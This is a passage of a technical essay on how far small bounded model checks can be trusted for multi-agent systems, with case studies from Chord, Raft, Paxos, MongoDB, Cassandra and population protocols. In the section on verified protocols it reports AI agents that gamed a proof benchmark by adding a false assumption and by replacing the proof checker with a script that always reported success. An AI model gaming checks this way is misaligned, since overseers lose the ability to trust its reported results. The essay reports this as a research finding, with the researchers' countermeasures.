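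Free conversation most clearly violates the condition on communication. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's agents interact only through a small set of joint actions, whereas language-model agents can send any text to any other agent. The lock doesn't depend on these conversations as long as agents can obtain it only through the host. For credentials, the cryptographic model may fit better, because its attacker can already send any message it can construct. An engineer can treat everything the language models write as coming from the attacker and only the host programs as honest, but the credentials must then stay out of the models' contexts. Kleiner and Roscoe's method still doesn't cover delegation chains of unlimited length.

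Agents must also not be able to count their peers without limit. A language model can easily do this, for example by following a plan once most of the other agents have agreed. Host software can count up to a fixed number, as the swarm model does, but the number needed for a majority grows with the deployment. Shared budgets are a less obvious form of counting. If all agents share a budget of 1,000 tool calls and each makes one, the budget first falls short when there are 1,001 agents. The simulation test would fail here because an agent may be ready to make a call when the environment has none left.

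The last condition is that the environment stays fixed. A model can account for changing web pages by letting a page contain anything, but it cannot account for an unforeseen tool, because the original template does not include that tool's actions. The lock example meets this condition only while the set of files and the rules for access stay the same. If agents can create files, each with its own lock, the environment gains new states during the run. Two agents can then each hold a lock that the other is waiting for and block each other forever, which cannot happen in the model with one lock.

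## The evidence that most errors show in small configurations

No cutoff theorem covers most of the rules that a deployment of language-model agents must obey. Engineers who check small configurations anyway usually rely on the *small-scope hypothesis* of Daniel Jackson, who created the modelling language Alloy. Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012), in *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, trace it to a 1996 paper by Jackson and Damon. The hypothesis is that testing a program on every input within some small scope finds a high proportion of errors. Momtahan, in *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy*, states it as "most bugs occur at small enough scopes to be checked".

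"Small" often means three to five objects of each kind, according to *Larger scope to make sure?*, a discussion among Alloy users. Sequences of steps often need a higher limit, so Alloy's default for them is ten steps.

### A claim about most errors, not about one system

Every error has a smallest configuration in which it can occur. In the permission example, that configuration has six agents. The hypothesis is that this size is small for most errors, but it does not give the size for any particular system. Momtahan contrasts the hypothesis with a small model theorem, which gives certain formulas a threshold scope that works like a cutoff.

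Oetsch and colleagues proved that the hypothesis cannot become such a theorem for a simple class of logic programs, because no procedure can decide in every case whether a program that passes all inputs of a given scope is correct.

The chance that a system is safe after passing a check depends on how common errors are among the systems checked, as well as on the share of errors that show in small configurations. Suppose 90% of errors show with three agents or fewer, and a team checks 100 designs with up to three agents. If 40 of the designs contain one error each, the check catches 36 of them and passes 64 designs, of which four, or about 6%, are faulty. If all 100 designs contain one error each, the check catches 90, and all ten designs that pass are faulty.

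Jackson (2008) does not treat a pass as proof either. His conference talk *hazards of verification* lists finite scope as one cause of "unsound confirmation", in which a check approves something that is wrong.

### Planted faults

Researchers can plant errors in code and measure how many each scope catches. Andoni and three colleagues did this in a 2002 draft, and *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, by Marinov, Andoni and colleagues, describes a fuller version. They took correct code for ten data structures, such as search trees and linked lists. A program then made 2,595 faulty copies, called *mutants*, with small changes such as replacing "<" with "<=" or one variable with another. A second program generated every valid input up to a given scope, for example every search tree with at most three nodes. A mutant counted as caught if it behaved differently from the original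 on at least one input.

The largest scopes were five to seven, depending on the data structure. At those scopes, the tests caught between 89% and 99.6% of the mutants, and more than 90% for eight of the ten structures. Some of the remaining mutants were harmless because they didn't change what the code did.

A single extra object can expose a fault. One planted fault changed the body of a loop in the code that removes an item from a search tree. In trees with up to four nodes, the loop runs at most once and the change has no effect. With five nodes, the loop has to run twice, and the faulty version never stops. Tests with up to four nodes had executed every line of that code, so full coverage did not show that the scope was large enough. For five of the ten structures, the share of mutants caught was still rising at the last increase in scope. The largest rise was from 81% to 89%.

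Oetsch and colleagues repeated the experiment with answer-set programs, in which a programmer writes logical rules that describe a solution and a solver finds it. They used 20 problems from a programming competition, with up to 300 mutants each. The scope was the number of different constants in the input, such as the nodes and colours in a graph-colouring problem. For graph colouring, tests at scope 2 caught 22% of the mutants, tests at scope 3 caught 43% and tests at scope 4 caught 95%. For a labyrinth problem, tests caught 6% at scope 6, 7% at scope 7 and 94% at scope 8.

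At the largest scopes tested, the share of mutants caught ranged from 67% to 100%. Oetsch and colleagues conclude that small scopes caught all the mutants that really differed from the original. Their conclusion rests partly on inspecting the surviving mutants by hand, in some cases only a random sample. The percentages alone would not support it, because in one problem the share rose from 47% to 75% at the last increase in scope.

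Both experiments compared each mutant with a correct original. Engineers checking a new design have no such original, only the properties they wrote down, so a fault that violates none of those properties will go undetected at any scope. A 2025 re-evaluation of answer-set programs used actual test oracles, procedures for judging whether an output is right, instead of this comparison. Testing at small scopes could still find a high proportion of errors, but the results varied between problems and were reliable only with suitable oracles.

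Some programs have no valid input at small sizes. The noughts-and-crosses program in *Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!* (2021), for example, needs an array of nine elements, one for each square. A medium scope gave the best results for 23 of 31 programs in that study. But a test that exceeded its 60-second limit counted as a miss, so larger inputs might have revealed more errors if given more time.

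It is also unclear how well planted faults represent design errors. Marinov and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that tests which catch many planted faults are likely to catch real ones. That is reasonable evidence about slips in code, but design errors often come from situations the designers never considered, such as an agent losing its permission while its request is on the way. Changing one symbol in a correct program is unlikely to produce an error like that, or like the one in Amazon's DynamoDB that took 35 steps to appear.

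### Failures of deployed systems

Real failures avoid this problem. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied 198 severe failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data on many machines. They drew the failures at random from the developers' records and worked out the smallest number of machines, or nodes, that each one needed:

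| Number of nodes | Share of failures that can occur |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| Up to 2 | 84% |
| Up to 3 | 98% |

One failure needed more than 1,024 nodes, and all the others needed fewer than ten. The exception occurred when the number of simultaneous connections exceeded an operating system limit and the code did not handle the resulting error.

Yuan and colleagues reproduced only 73 of the 198 failures. For the rest, they relied on the reports, the developers' discussions, the logs and the code, and two people examined each failure separately. They judged that a unit test, a short program that tests one part of the software, could reproduce 77% of the failures. Such a test can start three processes on one machine and force events into the order that caused the failure. The 98% therefore means that these failures can happen on three nodes once someone knows what to do. An ordinary three-node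 test might still miss them, and the developers' own tests had missed them.

In 77% of the failures, at least two events had to happen, and in most of those cases the order mattered. This is encouraging for model checking, because a checker tries every order, so a person writing tests doesn't have to guess the right one.

However, the model has to include the events that the failures depend on. Starting a service was necessary for 58% of the failures, an unreachable node for 24%, a change of settings for 23%, and adding a node to a running system for 15%. If every agent in a model is running from the start, every tool always responds, and the settings never change, the model contains none of these events, no matter how many agents it has.

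A failure that needs only a few nodes may still need a long run. About a quarter of the failures triggered by starting a service happened in systems that had been running for a long time. For example, one database starts its table-splitting service only when a table has grown past a certain size. *Compactly Solvable Languages* (2025), a document from the Bosque programming-language project, similarly distinguishes small inputs from short executions. It argues that model checkers cover short executions and can miss simple errors with small inputs.

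Yuan and colleagues also accept that failures are more likely on large clusters, which run more varied work and have more kinds of faults. A failure that three nodes can produce may still be rare on a cluster that small and common on one with 4,000 nodes.

### Errors that never enter the count

The sample included only failures that developers had confirmed and fixed. A failure that takes hundreds of machines to produce is harder to find, diagnose and fix, so it is less likely to be in the records. Bosque notes that people who report a bug are often expected to supply a reasonably simple way to reproduce it, which also favours failures that need few machines.

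Uneven diagnosis could greatly inflate the share of failures that appear to need few nodes. Suppose a system has 100 failures that need at most three nodes and 20 that need more. If developers diagnose 90 of the first group but only two of the second, 98% of the diagnosed failures will need at most three nodes, although the true share is 83%. Nobody knows the real rates of diagnosis. Sampling error matters less, because with 198 failures, the share of recorded failures that need more than three nodes is unlikely to be above about 5%.

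*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) shows how the search method can affect which bugs are counted. It tested programs that calculate large arrays of numbers and measured how many places in the output reveal each bug. Of 226 bugs, 218 showed at the first place sampled. The two rarest showed at only 0.3% and 0.1% of places, and the search found them after 32 and 1,289 places. A simpler search that checked places in order went through 668 and 9,083 of them in the same two programs without finding either bug. With only that search, the rarest bugs would have been missing from the data, and bugs would have looked even easier to find.

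None of these samples contains language-model agents. The failures that AgentThread found in the A2A protocol all occurred with at most four agents, but its model had four agents, so it could not have found failures that require more.

Whether agents have more failures than databases that appear only in large configurations depends partly on how the engineer models the agents. Suppose an agent accepts a false claim only after ten others have repeated it. In the real system, this failure needs eleven agents. In an over-approximation where an agent may accept any claim at any time, it can appear with two. Modeling the language model as able to do anything therefore makes some large failures appear in small configurations, but it also produces false alarms. It does not help with failures that depend on counts in the surrounding software, such as the votes needed for a majority or the messages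 needed to fill a queue.

### What small checks find that tests miss

Despite these gaps, small exhaustive checks have a good record of finding errors that other methods missed. Marinov and colleagues used ten data structures, including one from a system for locating services on a network. Exhaustive testing of small inputs revealed real bugs in that structure's original code. Kim and Kim ran a bounded check on a file-listing program used on many phones and network devices, and found four bugs. They also warn that a check can miss errors if it follows a loop too few times.

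In *Bounded verification of voting software*, Dennis, Yessenov and Jackson (2008) checked software whose developers had planned for verification from the start. They found that 19 of its 169 methods violated their specifications.

The comparison with random testing is less one-sided. Marinov and colleagues compared all the inputs of one scope with an equal number drawn at random from the next larger scope. The exhaustive set caught more mutants for five data structures, the random set for two, and they tied for three. The exhaustive set never won by more than one percentage point, but one of the random set's wins was by five. A team with time left after a small exhaustive check could therefore spend it on random runs of larger configurations.

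### Planting faults in a particular model

An engineer can run the same kind of experiment on the model of a particular deployment. The engineer first makes copies of the model, each with one fault. Good candidates are errors the team has already fixed, missing permission checks, and limits that are off by one. The engineer then checks every copy with one agent, two agents and so on, and records the size at which each fault first causes a violation. Each search should run until it finds no new states, because a search that stops after a fixed number of steps can miss a violation that needs more steps rather than more agents.

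Suppose a company plants 40 faults in a model of its delegation software and gets these results:

| Agents | Faults first caught at this size | Total caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 17 | 23 |
| 3 | 9 | 32 |
| 4 | 3 | 35 |
| 5 | 0 | 35 |
| 6 | 0 | 35 |

In this example, the number of faults found stops rising at four agents, with five still undetected. The engineer reads those five and finds that three are harmless, because each removes a check that the software repeats elsewhere. The other two are serious. In one, the software stops cancelling delegated rights after six delegations along a chain, so the error needs eight agents. In the other, the list of agents that have lost their access holds 20 names and drops the oldest when it is full, so the error needs 21 agents. The correct result is therefore that four agents reveal 35 of the 37 harmful faults.

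Going from four agents to six caught no more faults of the kinds on this list, so checking more kinds of event might be a better use of the time. But catching 35 of the 37 faults does not imply a 95% chance of catching the next design error, because the engineer chose the faults rather than drawing them at random from the errors that designers make.

The share of errors found can level off and then rise again. In a puzzle about pushing boxes, Oetsch and colleagues caught 60% of the mutants at scopes 4 and 5, 84% at scopes 6 and 7, and 94% at scope 8. Going from scope 4 to scope 5 added little to test, because the number of inputs rose only from 256 to 384, but at scope 6 the number jumped to 36,864. It is therefore worth recording how many new states each increase adds, and which steps of the agent template have never occurred. Dennis (2009), in *A Relational Framework for Bounded Program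 Verification*, built a similar measure into a checker for program code. When it finds no violation, the checker can report how thoroughly it covered the code, which helps the user decide whether to raise the limits.

Faults that depend on a fixed capacity are easier to expose by shrinking the capacity than by adding agents. In the blog post *Testing with Small Capacities*, computer scientist Regehr recommends shrinking capacities to find errors outside the small-scope hypothesis, such as mishandling a full 10,000-place buffer. In the delegation example, cutting the list from 20 names to two makes the error appear with three agents, and stopping the cancellation after one delegation instead of six does the same for the other fault. Regehr cautions that some software cannot work with very small capacities, so a failure may come from the reduced limit rather than a design mistake. The engineer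 also has to know that a limit exists before shrinking it.

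## Documented bugs that earlier checks and proofs missed

Bugs that survived real checks and proofs show which limits matter in practice, while planted faults show which errors a check of one particular model can catch. Some of the best-known cases are weaker evidence about bounded checking than they seem, because a written proof or ordinary testing missed the bug and nobody has documented an earlier bounded check.

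### Chord

Chord is a protocol for storing data across many computers without a central server. Each computer, or node, has a number, and together they form a ring in numerical order. Every node keeps a *successor list* of the next few nodes round the ring, so it can skip any that crash. Nodes can join or crash at any time, and the others repair their lists by querying their neighbours. The protocol is correct if these repairs let every node reach every other once joins and crashes stop for long enough.

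The designers of the Chord protocol presented it in 2001 and named "provable correctness" as one of its distinguishing features. A later paper listed seven invariants. Zave (2015), in *How to Make Chord Correct*, reports that a simple Alloy model had shown that none of the seven holds. Zave mentions no earlier bounded check of the protocol, so here small models exposed errors that informal reasoning had missed. Basin, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes a Village*, write that Amazon Web Services employees credit this result with motivating them to start using formal methods.

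One of the failures needs only three nodes. Suppose each node's successor list has two places, which should protect the node against one crash. The original protocol starts with a single node, say node 48, which is its own successor. Nodes 37 and 62 join, and each puts 48 in both places on its list. If 48 then crashes, 37 and 62 cannot find each other.

Zave found it much harder to fix the protocol than to find flaws in it. The fix needed an inductive invariant, a condition that every join, crash and repair step must preserve. Alloy tested each kind of step from every state that satisfied a draft of this invariant. The checks therefore did not limit the number of steps in a run, but they did limit the number of nodes and the length of the lists.

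One draft combined six plausible conditions, such as "the ring is in numerical order" and "no list names a node twice". It failed with five nodes: 3, 20, 31, 45 and 52. Node 52 had 3 and 45 in its list, although 20 and 31 lie between them. When 3 crashed, 52 moved on to 45, whose successor was 20. The ring then ran out of order, from 52 to 45, 20, 31 and back to 52. The protocol cannot repair that.

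With lists of two places, Zave found many counterexamples to the drafts at six nodes that a check limited to five would have missed. Increasing the number of nodes to seven or more produced no new ones, and neither did lengthening the lists to three places.

Some of the new counterexamples may start from states that no real network can reach. To find out, Zave tried to generate every reachable state with Spin, another model checker, but the search was too large even for a simpler model with five nodes. An ordinary search from the starting state would therefore have had to stop before reaching six nodes, the size at which the new counterexamples appeared.

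Zave checked the final model with up to nine nodes and lists of up to three places. In 2015, Zave argued that this was enough to count as a proof, partly because no new behaviour had appeared after six nodes. The lack of new behaviour is evidence, but the box-pushing puzzle in the previous section showed that new behaviour can still appear at larger sizes. *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces* (Zave, 2016) then added an informal proof for networks of any size.

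The proof relies on *principal nodes*, which are nodes that no list skips. If each list has r places, the network needs at least r+1 principal nodes, and every list must contain at least one live node. If a list went all the way round the ring, the node and its list would together include some node x twice, along with every other principal node, of which there are at least r. That would take at least r+2 places, but a node and its list have only r+1. The argument does not depend on the size of the network, so a few principal nodes can be enough even for a network of millions.

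The general proof removes the limit of nine nodes, and the Alloy check guards against human error in the proof. Both assume that nodes can reliably tell when another node has crashed. The proof also excludes one deadlock, in which every node in the ring waits for its successor at the same time, as too unlikely to matter. This exclusion is easier to justify for large rings than for small ones.

Zave also found that, once the operations were correct, the remaining problems could occur only in small rings, where a node's list can wrap all the way around the ring. The 2015 version of the repair therefore needs r+1 permanent nodes only until the ring has grown to perhaps three times that number. Extra nodes in Chord can prevent a failure by filling the other nodes' lists, whereas an extra agent in the permission example can never remove a violation. A clean result for a large Chord network would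 not cover its first hours, when it was still small, and the same applies to an agent deployment that grows from two agents to 500.

### One router instead of two

The clearest recent case of a check that was too small concerns the database MongoDB. For *TLAPS-Bench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 95 TLA+ specifications to test whether AI agents could prove them correct. They found 46 problems, even though engineers had already model checked most of the specifications heavily.

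One specification violated *snapshot isolation*, which requires each transaction to see the database as it was at a single moment. Requests reach the database through programs called routers. The specification let one transaction use two routers with different read times, so the transaction could combine data from two moments. An AI agent found the violation. Earlier model checking had missed it because it used only one router, and therefore only one read time. Checking more transactions or longer runs would not have exposed it.

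This was an error in the specification, and Cheng and colleagues do not say that MongoDB's software shares it. A proof for any number of routers would remove the limit, but such proofs are still hard to obtain. The best model in the study proved 31 of 70 selected properties, and no model proved snapshot isolation for MongoDB. For the consensus protocol in Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, two models proved that committed logs only grow, but none proved that the committed logs of different servers agree.

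### Three computers and 24 steps

Egalitarian Paxos keeps copies of a database consistent without a leader. For each command, the computers agree on which other commands must run before it. They vote in numbered rounds called ballots. A computer that starts a new ballot asks a majority how they last voted and adopts the vote from the highest ballot. Each computer must therefore remember two numbers, the last ballot it joined and the last one it voted in.

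Sutra (2019), in *On the correctness of Egalitarian Paxos*, found that both the TLA+ specification and the program code stored only the number of the last ballot joined. The following run shows why that is not enough:

1. In ballot 1, computer 3 votes that command B must wait for command A.
2. In ballot 2, computers 1 and 2 vote that B need not wait for anything. They are a majority, so this decision should be final.
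3. Computer 3 joins ballot 3 but does not vote. Its only ballot number is now 3, so its old vote looks newer than the votes from ballot 2.
4. Computer 1 starts ballot 4, asks computer 3, and adopts the old vote.

Computer 1 then records that B must wait for A, while computer 2 records that B need not wait, so the copies of the database can diverge.

The full run takes 24 steps, with only three computers and two commands. Sutra reports that TLC could not search that many states in a reasonable time. Sutra therefore wrote the run into the specification step by step and used TLC to confirm that the protocol allowed it. The paper mentions no earlier model-checking run, so it is unknown whether a limit on steps ever hid the bug. But the case shows that a search can be hard even with few computers.

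Comparing the code with the specification would not have exposed the error either, because both contained it. The pseudocode in the original paper seems to have stated the rule correctly.

*Making Democracy Work* (2025) describes a new bug that fixing the ballot numbers did not remove. Recovery from a failure can get stuck forever, even if users submit only finitely many commands. The paper also criticises the existing proofs for one version of the protocol because they never refer to the pseudocode, and presents a corrected protocol with a new proof.

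In *Agora*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) had AI agents invent failure scenarios and write a test for each, which uncovered nine more logic bugs in a research implementation. In one scenario, a computer runs a command and crashes before telling the others. The computer that recovers the command recalculates what must run first instead of keeping the original answer, so a newer command can end up ahead of the recovered one. Triggering this bug takes three computers, two commands and one crash. Liu and colleagues describe no earlier formal check of the code.

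For *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write TLA+ models of 48 existing systems and reproduce TLC's counterexamples in the real software. Model checking exposed 200 bugs. The median counterexample had nine steps, and about one in ten had 18 or more. A limit of 12 steps would therefore have missed between about a tenth and a half of these bugs.

The true share of long runs is probably higher, because a search with a time limit reaches short runs first. Random sampling of long runs, rather than this kind of search, found 13 of the 200 bugs. The agents also shortened some runs by merging several steps, such as a whole leader election, into one.

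### Events the model left out

In Raft, the protocol mentioned earlier for keeping copies of data consistent, a leader adds entries to a shared log. An entry is committed once a majority of the servers have stored it. In a 2014 dissertation, Ongaro, one of Raft's designers, proposed changing a group's membership by adding or removing one server at a time. Ongaro argued that this was safe because any majority of the old group shares at least one server with any majority of the new one.

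In 2015, Ongaro announced that the method was unsafe if two leaders each started a change. Suppose server A leads a group of four, A to D:

1. A starts to add server E. Only A and E store this change before A loses contact with the others.
2. B, C and D elect B as leader. B has not heard of E, and removes A. The group is now B, C and D, so the change is committed once B and C have stored it.
3. A returns and still believes that the group has five members. D has stored neither change, so it votes for A. With the votes of A, D and E, A becomes leader and overwrites B's committed change.

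Each new group differs from the original by one server, but the two new groups differ from each other by two, so the majorities {B, C} and {A, D, E} have no server in common. If both leaders remove a server instead, the failure can occur with only four servers.

The fix requires a new leader to commit an entry of its own before it changes the membership. In the example, B's entry would have to reach three of the original four servers, including D. D would then refuse to vote for A because A's log is out of date.

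Raft's designers had published a formal specification and a safety proof, but these covered only the basic algorithm with a fixed set of servers. Checking that model could not have found the membership-change bug, however many servers it included, because no step in the model added or removed a server. Membership changes still cause bugs. *Specula* reports one in RabbitMQ's Raft library, where a server can crash when a new leader overwrites an uncommitted membership change.

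Models can also leave out restarts. Liu and colleagues' agents found a failure caused by a restart in an implementation of HotStuff, a protocol designed to tolerate malicious servers. Each server keeps a *lock* that stops it from voting for a conflicting version of the history. The code stores the lock only in memory, so a restart resets it to its initial state. Malicious leaders can then win the restarted server's vote for a false history. The example has only four servers, one of them malicious, but a model without restarts could not produce it. Again, the researchers describe no earlier formal check.

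Modellers sometimes leave out events on purpose. For one search in *Specula*, the agents set the permitted number of crashes to zero to focus TLC's search on outdated reads. This is a sensible way to look for a particular bug, but a clean result from such a model doesn't cover runs with crashes.

### Bugs around a verified protocol

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. These proofs are not limited to a small number of nodes or steps, but the researchers still found 16 bugs through code review and testing.

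Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the unverified code that connects the protocols to the network, the disk and the operating system. The other five were in the specifications and the verification tools, and none was in the verified protocols.

Software for language-model agents has a lot of connecting code that extracts tool requests from a model's reply, stores credentials and retries failed calls. A proof about delegation rules does not show that this code follows them.

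The tools need more protection when AI agents write the proofs. In *TLAPS-Bench*, Cheng and colleagues caught one agent adding a false assumption, from which any statement can be proved. Another replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success. The researchers therefore made the specifications read-only and graded every proof with a fresh copy of the checker. They also had to work around a bug that made the proof system expand one kind of nested definition incorrectly.

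### The cases by cause

Zheng and Zhang sort the counterexamples from their protocol checks by where the fault lies: in the specification, the implementation, both, the formal model, or an ambiguous source document. This helps an engineer decide what to repair. Sorting bugs by what hid them from earlier checks, or what could have hidden them if no earlier check is recorded, is more useful for deciding what to change in the next check. Chord's original errors and the bugs in verification tools fit none of the usual causes, so they have a separate row.

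| Cause | Case | Earlier check or proof | What it missed or could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few nodes | MongoDB specification | Model checking with one router | A transaction that uses two routers |
| Too few nodes | Drafts of the Chord repair | Zave's own checks with five nodes | Many new counterexamples with six nodes |
| Too few steps | Ballot numbers in Egalitarian Paxos | No bounded check documented | A run of 24 steps |
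| Omitted faults or events | Raft membership change | Specification and proof for a fixed group | Two leaders that each change the group |
| Omitted faults or events | HotStuff implementation | No formal check documented | A restart that erases a server's lock |
| Wrong property | Specification bugs found by Fonseca and colleagues | Machine-checked proofs | Errors in the specifications |
| Code that differs from the model | Eleven bugs found by Fonseca and colleagues | Machine-checked proofs | Errors in unverified connecting code |
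| Faulty proof or tool | Original Chord; tool bugs found by Fonseca and colleagues | Informal argument for Chord; machine-checked proofs for the others | Seven false invariants; errors in the verification tools |

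## Failures that begin only in large populations

In the permission example, the violation needed six agents because one had to stay on each of the five lower levels. With other templates, a violation may not appear until the population is far larger, even though each agent has only a few states.

In one such model, agents meet only in pairs. Each agent holds a number and starts with 1. When two agents with the same power of two meet, one takes the sum and the other drops to 0. All other meetings change nothing. The value 1,024 is unsafe. The template has only 12 states: 0 and the eleven powers of two from 1 to 1,024. *Lower Bounds on the State Complexity of Population Protocols* (Czerner, Esparza and Leroux, 2021) uses almost the same model to show how few states agents need to detect that their population has reached a certain size.

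### Twelve states and 1,024 agents

A merger moves value from one agent to another without creating any, so n agents always hold a total of n. An agent can therefore hold 1,024 only if there are at least 1,024 agents. With exactly 1,024, the violation is possible. The agents merge in 512 pairs, the 512 agents still holding value merge in 256 pairs, and so on until one agent holds all 1,024 after 1,023 mergers.

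Every check with up to 1,023 agents passes, even if it covers runs of every length. Searching at the critical size of 1,024 would take a lot of computation. Even if the checker treats the agents as interchangeable, there are about 2.3 billion reachable states, one for each way of splitting 1,024 into powers of two, and TLC would reach the violation last. The conserved total is an inductive invariant that proves in one line that 500 agents are safe. It also shows that the deployment stops being safe if it grows to 1,024.

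An engineer can see what a small check missed by listing the steps that never occurred. Eight agents can perform only three of the template's ten kinds of merger, so the list would show that most of the template remains untested.

### How large the threshold can be

Computer scientists call systems like this *population protocols*. Identical agents with a fixed number of states meet in pairs and change state according to fixed rules. In a standard problem, a flock of birds carries temperature sensors that can communicate only at close range, and the sensors have to determine whether at least d birds are sick.

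Without a special agent such as an orchestrator, there is a limit on how large a population must be before a reachable unsafe state can appear. Suppose some agent can enter state p in a population of 100, and some agent can enter state q in a population of 60. A population of 160 can then produce both, because the two groups can run without interacting until the agents in p and q meet. If that meeting leads to a new state, 160 agents are enough to reach it.

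*New Bounds for the Flock-of-Birds Problem* (Kozachinskiy, 2021) uses this argument in a proof which implies that, if the template has b states, any state that can occur at all can occur with 2^(b−1) agents. For 12 states, that is 2,048 agents. This number is a cutoff for the invariant "no agent enters the unsafe state", because any extra agents can always take no part.

To check only whether some population can reach the unsafe state, an engineer can adapt Emerson and Kahlon's method of growing a set of reachable states. In the merging model, the set starts as {1} and contains all 12 states after ten rounds.

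The argument fails when there is an orchestrator, because putting two populations side by side would produce two orchestrators. *Large Flocks of Small Birds* (Blondin, Esparza and Jaax, 2018) constructs protocols with two such agents, called leaders. In these protocols, no agent can enter the alarm state until the population reaches a size c, and the number of states grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of c. The threshold is therefore double-exponential in the number of states, so adding a few states can square it rather than double it.

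*Leaderless Population Protocols Decide Double-exponential Thresholds* (Czerner, 2022) shows that similar growth is possible without leaders. A number of states proportional to n is enough for a threshold of at least 2^(2^n). The construction arranges counters in levels. Two counters that each distinguish k values can together distinguish k² values, so each level squares the limit of the one below, from 2 to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then more than four billion. Most researchers had expected thresholds without leaders to grow only exponentially.

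Czerner's result is about what the agents eventually agree on, so it does not contradict the limit of 2^(b−1). In a small population, some agents may wrongly output "yes, the threshold has been reached" for a while, then switch to "no". A check that no agent ever outputs "yes" would therefore fail at a small size, but a check that the agents eventually settle on "no" could pass for every population up to billions and fail after that.

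Upper bounds also exist for this kind of property, but they are too large to be useful. Czerner and colleagues proved that a protocol with n states and no leaders has a threshold of at most 2^((2n+2)!). For 12 states, the exponent is about 4 × 10²⁶. Esparza (2021) writes in *Population Protocols* that an algorithm can decide whether a protocol gives the right answer for every population size, but its worst-case running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Tools can still verify many protocols from the literature.

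Researchers designed these protocols to have large thresholds, and agents built for ordinary work may never count that high by accident. But a rule for pooling budgets could closely resemble the merging model. If two agents with equal spending limits can combine them, and a limit of 1,024 units allows payments without review, the 12-state template describes the flaw exactly.

### Cassandra issue 6127

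The merging violation exists in the model, so a large enough search would find it, but many failures of large deployed systems are missing from an untimed model of any size. *ScaleCheck* (Stuardo, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues) collected 55 bugs with symptoms that appear only at scale, reported in deployments of seven distributed systems with 100 to 1,900 nodes.

Of the 55 bugs, 52 came from loops over data that grows with the system, such as a list of all nodes. In 15 of these the loop used too much processor time, in 26 it accessed the disk, and in 11 it involved locks that made other work wait. Forty of the 52 were in operations such as starting a cluster or removing a node, which run much less often than ordinary reads and writes.

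This is consistent with Yuan and colleagues' finding that three nodes are enough to reproduce 98% of severe failures. Yuan's team sampled failures of all kinds, while Stuardo and colleagues looked only for bugs that depend on scale. The Stuardo collection shows that such bugs are widespread, but it cannot show what share of all bugs they make up.

One of them, issue 6127, affected Cassandra, a database that spreads its data over a ring of nodes. It occurred when a large cluster started from scratch:

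1. Every second, each node sends its view of the ring to other nodes. The message includes a version number for each node, which keeps rising while that node is alive.
2. At the start, the nodes do not know one another, so the messages contain many changes. To process them, a node runs nested loops over lists that grow with the number of nodes N, and the work grows with N³.
3. In a large cluster, messages arrive faster than a node can process them. Node X is still passing on version 1 of node Y's entry when Y has already reached version 9.
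4. Node Z hears nothing new about Y for too long and marks it as dead.
5. The delayed news arrives, and Z marks Y as alive again. Across the cluster, this happens thousands of times.

Y never crashed, but while other nodes consider it dead, users may be unable to reach its data.

*Scalability Bugs* (Leesatapornwongsa, Stuardo and colleagues, 2017) reports processing times between 0.001 and 4 seconds in tests of Cassandra. With cubic growth, a message that takes 0.001 seconds to process with 32 nodes would take 0.064 seconds with 128 nodes and about 4.1 seconds with 512. If one message arrives per second, nodes in the two smaller clusters easily keep up, but a node in the 512-node cluster processes only about 15 of the 60 messages that arrive each minute, so its backlog keeps growing.

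An untimed model cannot represent this, because it treats processing a message as one step, whether the work takes a millisecond or four seconds. If the modeller lets any node suspect any other at any time, the checker finds a false alarm with two or three nodes, and the result is the same for a healthy cluster of 50 as for an unstable one of 500. If the modeller instead assumes that nodes can always tell whether another node is alive, as Zave did for Chord, the failure cannot occur in the model at any size. Cassandra's developers had adopted their failure detector partly because it was designed to scale, but according to Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues, the original model and proof did not account for processing time.

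Fixes for this type of bug may not last. Cassandra's developers sped up a calculation on the ring, then introduced virtual nodes, for example 256 per physical node. The calculation's input grew accordingly, and the instability returned.

Small runs can still help find such bugs. Stuardo and colleagues' tool adds nodes one at a time and records which data structures grow. The growth was clear with thirty nodes on one machine, before symptoms were visible. The tool then traces the loops that use these structures. It found 131 in Cassandra and 92 in the file system HDFS. To test them, a second program runs up to 512 nodes on one machine and replaces slow calculations with pauses of the recorded length. These tests uncovered four new bugs. In one, removing one node from a 512-node Cassandra cluster caused almost 100,000 false changes of status.

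A system of language-model agents can fail in the same way for a much simpler reason. If an orchestrator spends 0.2 seconds on each status report and every agent reports once a minute, it can serve at most 300 agents. With 500, it would have to do 100 seconds of work every minute. If it treats late reports as failures and restarts those tasks, it adds to its own load.

### Groups of language-model agents

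Group size can also change what language-model agents decide, even when nothing is overloaded. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), agents played a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they did not. Each agent saw the results of its last five games, but its prompt did not mention a larger group.

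Groups of 24 agents settled on a single letter with all four language models tested, and so did groups of up to 200. Some letters won more often than others, even when single agents had shown no preference. When there were only two letters, a preference emerged by an agent's third game because agents responded differently to equivalent histories of the two letters. Testing one agent with an empty memory would have missed this preference.

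The researchers then added committed agents, which always used the other letter. Above a certain share, called the *critical mass*, these agents converted the whole group. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the critical mass in that study ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the language model. A test with fewer than 50 agents cannot represent the low end of this range, because a single committed agent already makes up more than 2% of the group.

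Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, varied the size of the group directly, using four language models and eleven pairs of words. For large groups, they replaced live calls to the model with tables of its probabilities for every possible memory, after confirming that the two methods gave similar results. Three of their findings bear on small checks:

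- With the words "straight" and "gay", single Llama agents preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".
- With "Black" and "White", the result for one Qwen model kept changing with size up to about 10,000 agents.
- With two other pairs, large groups of Llama agents often never agreed, although small ones did.

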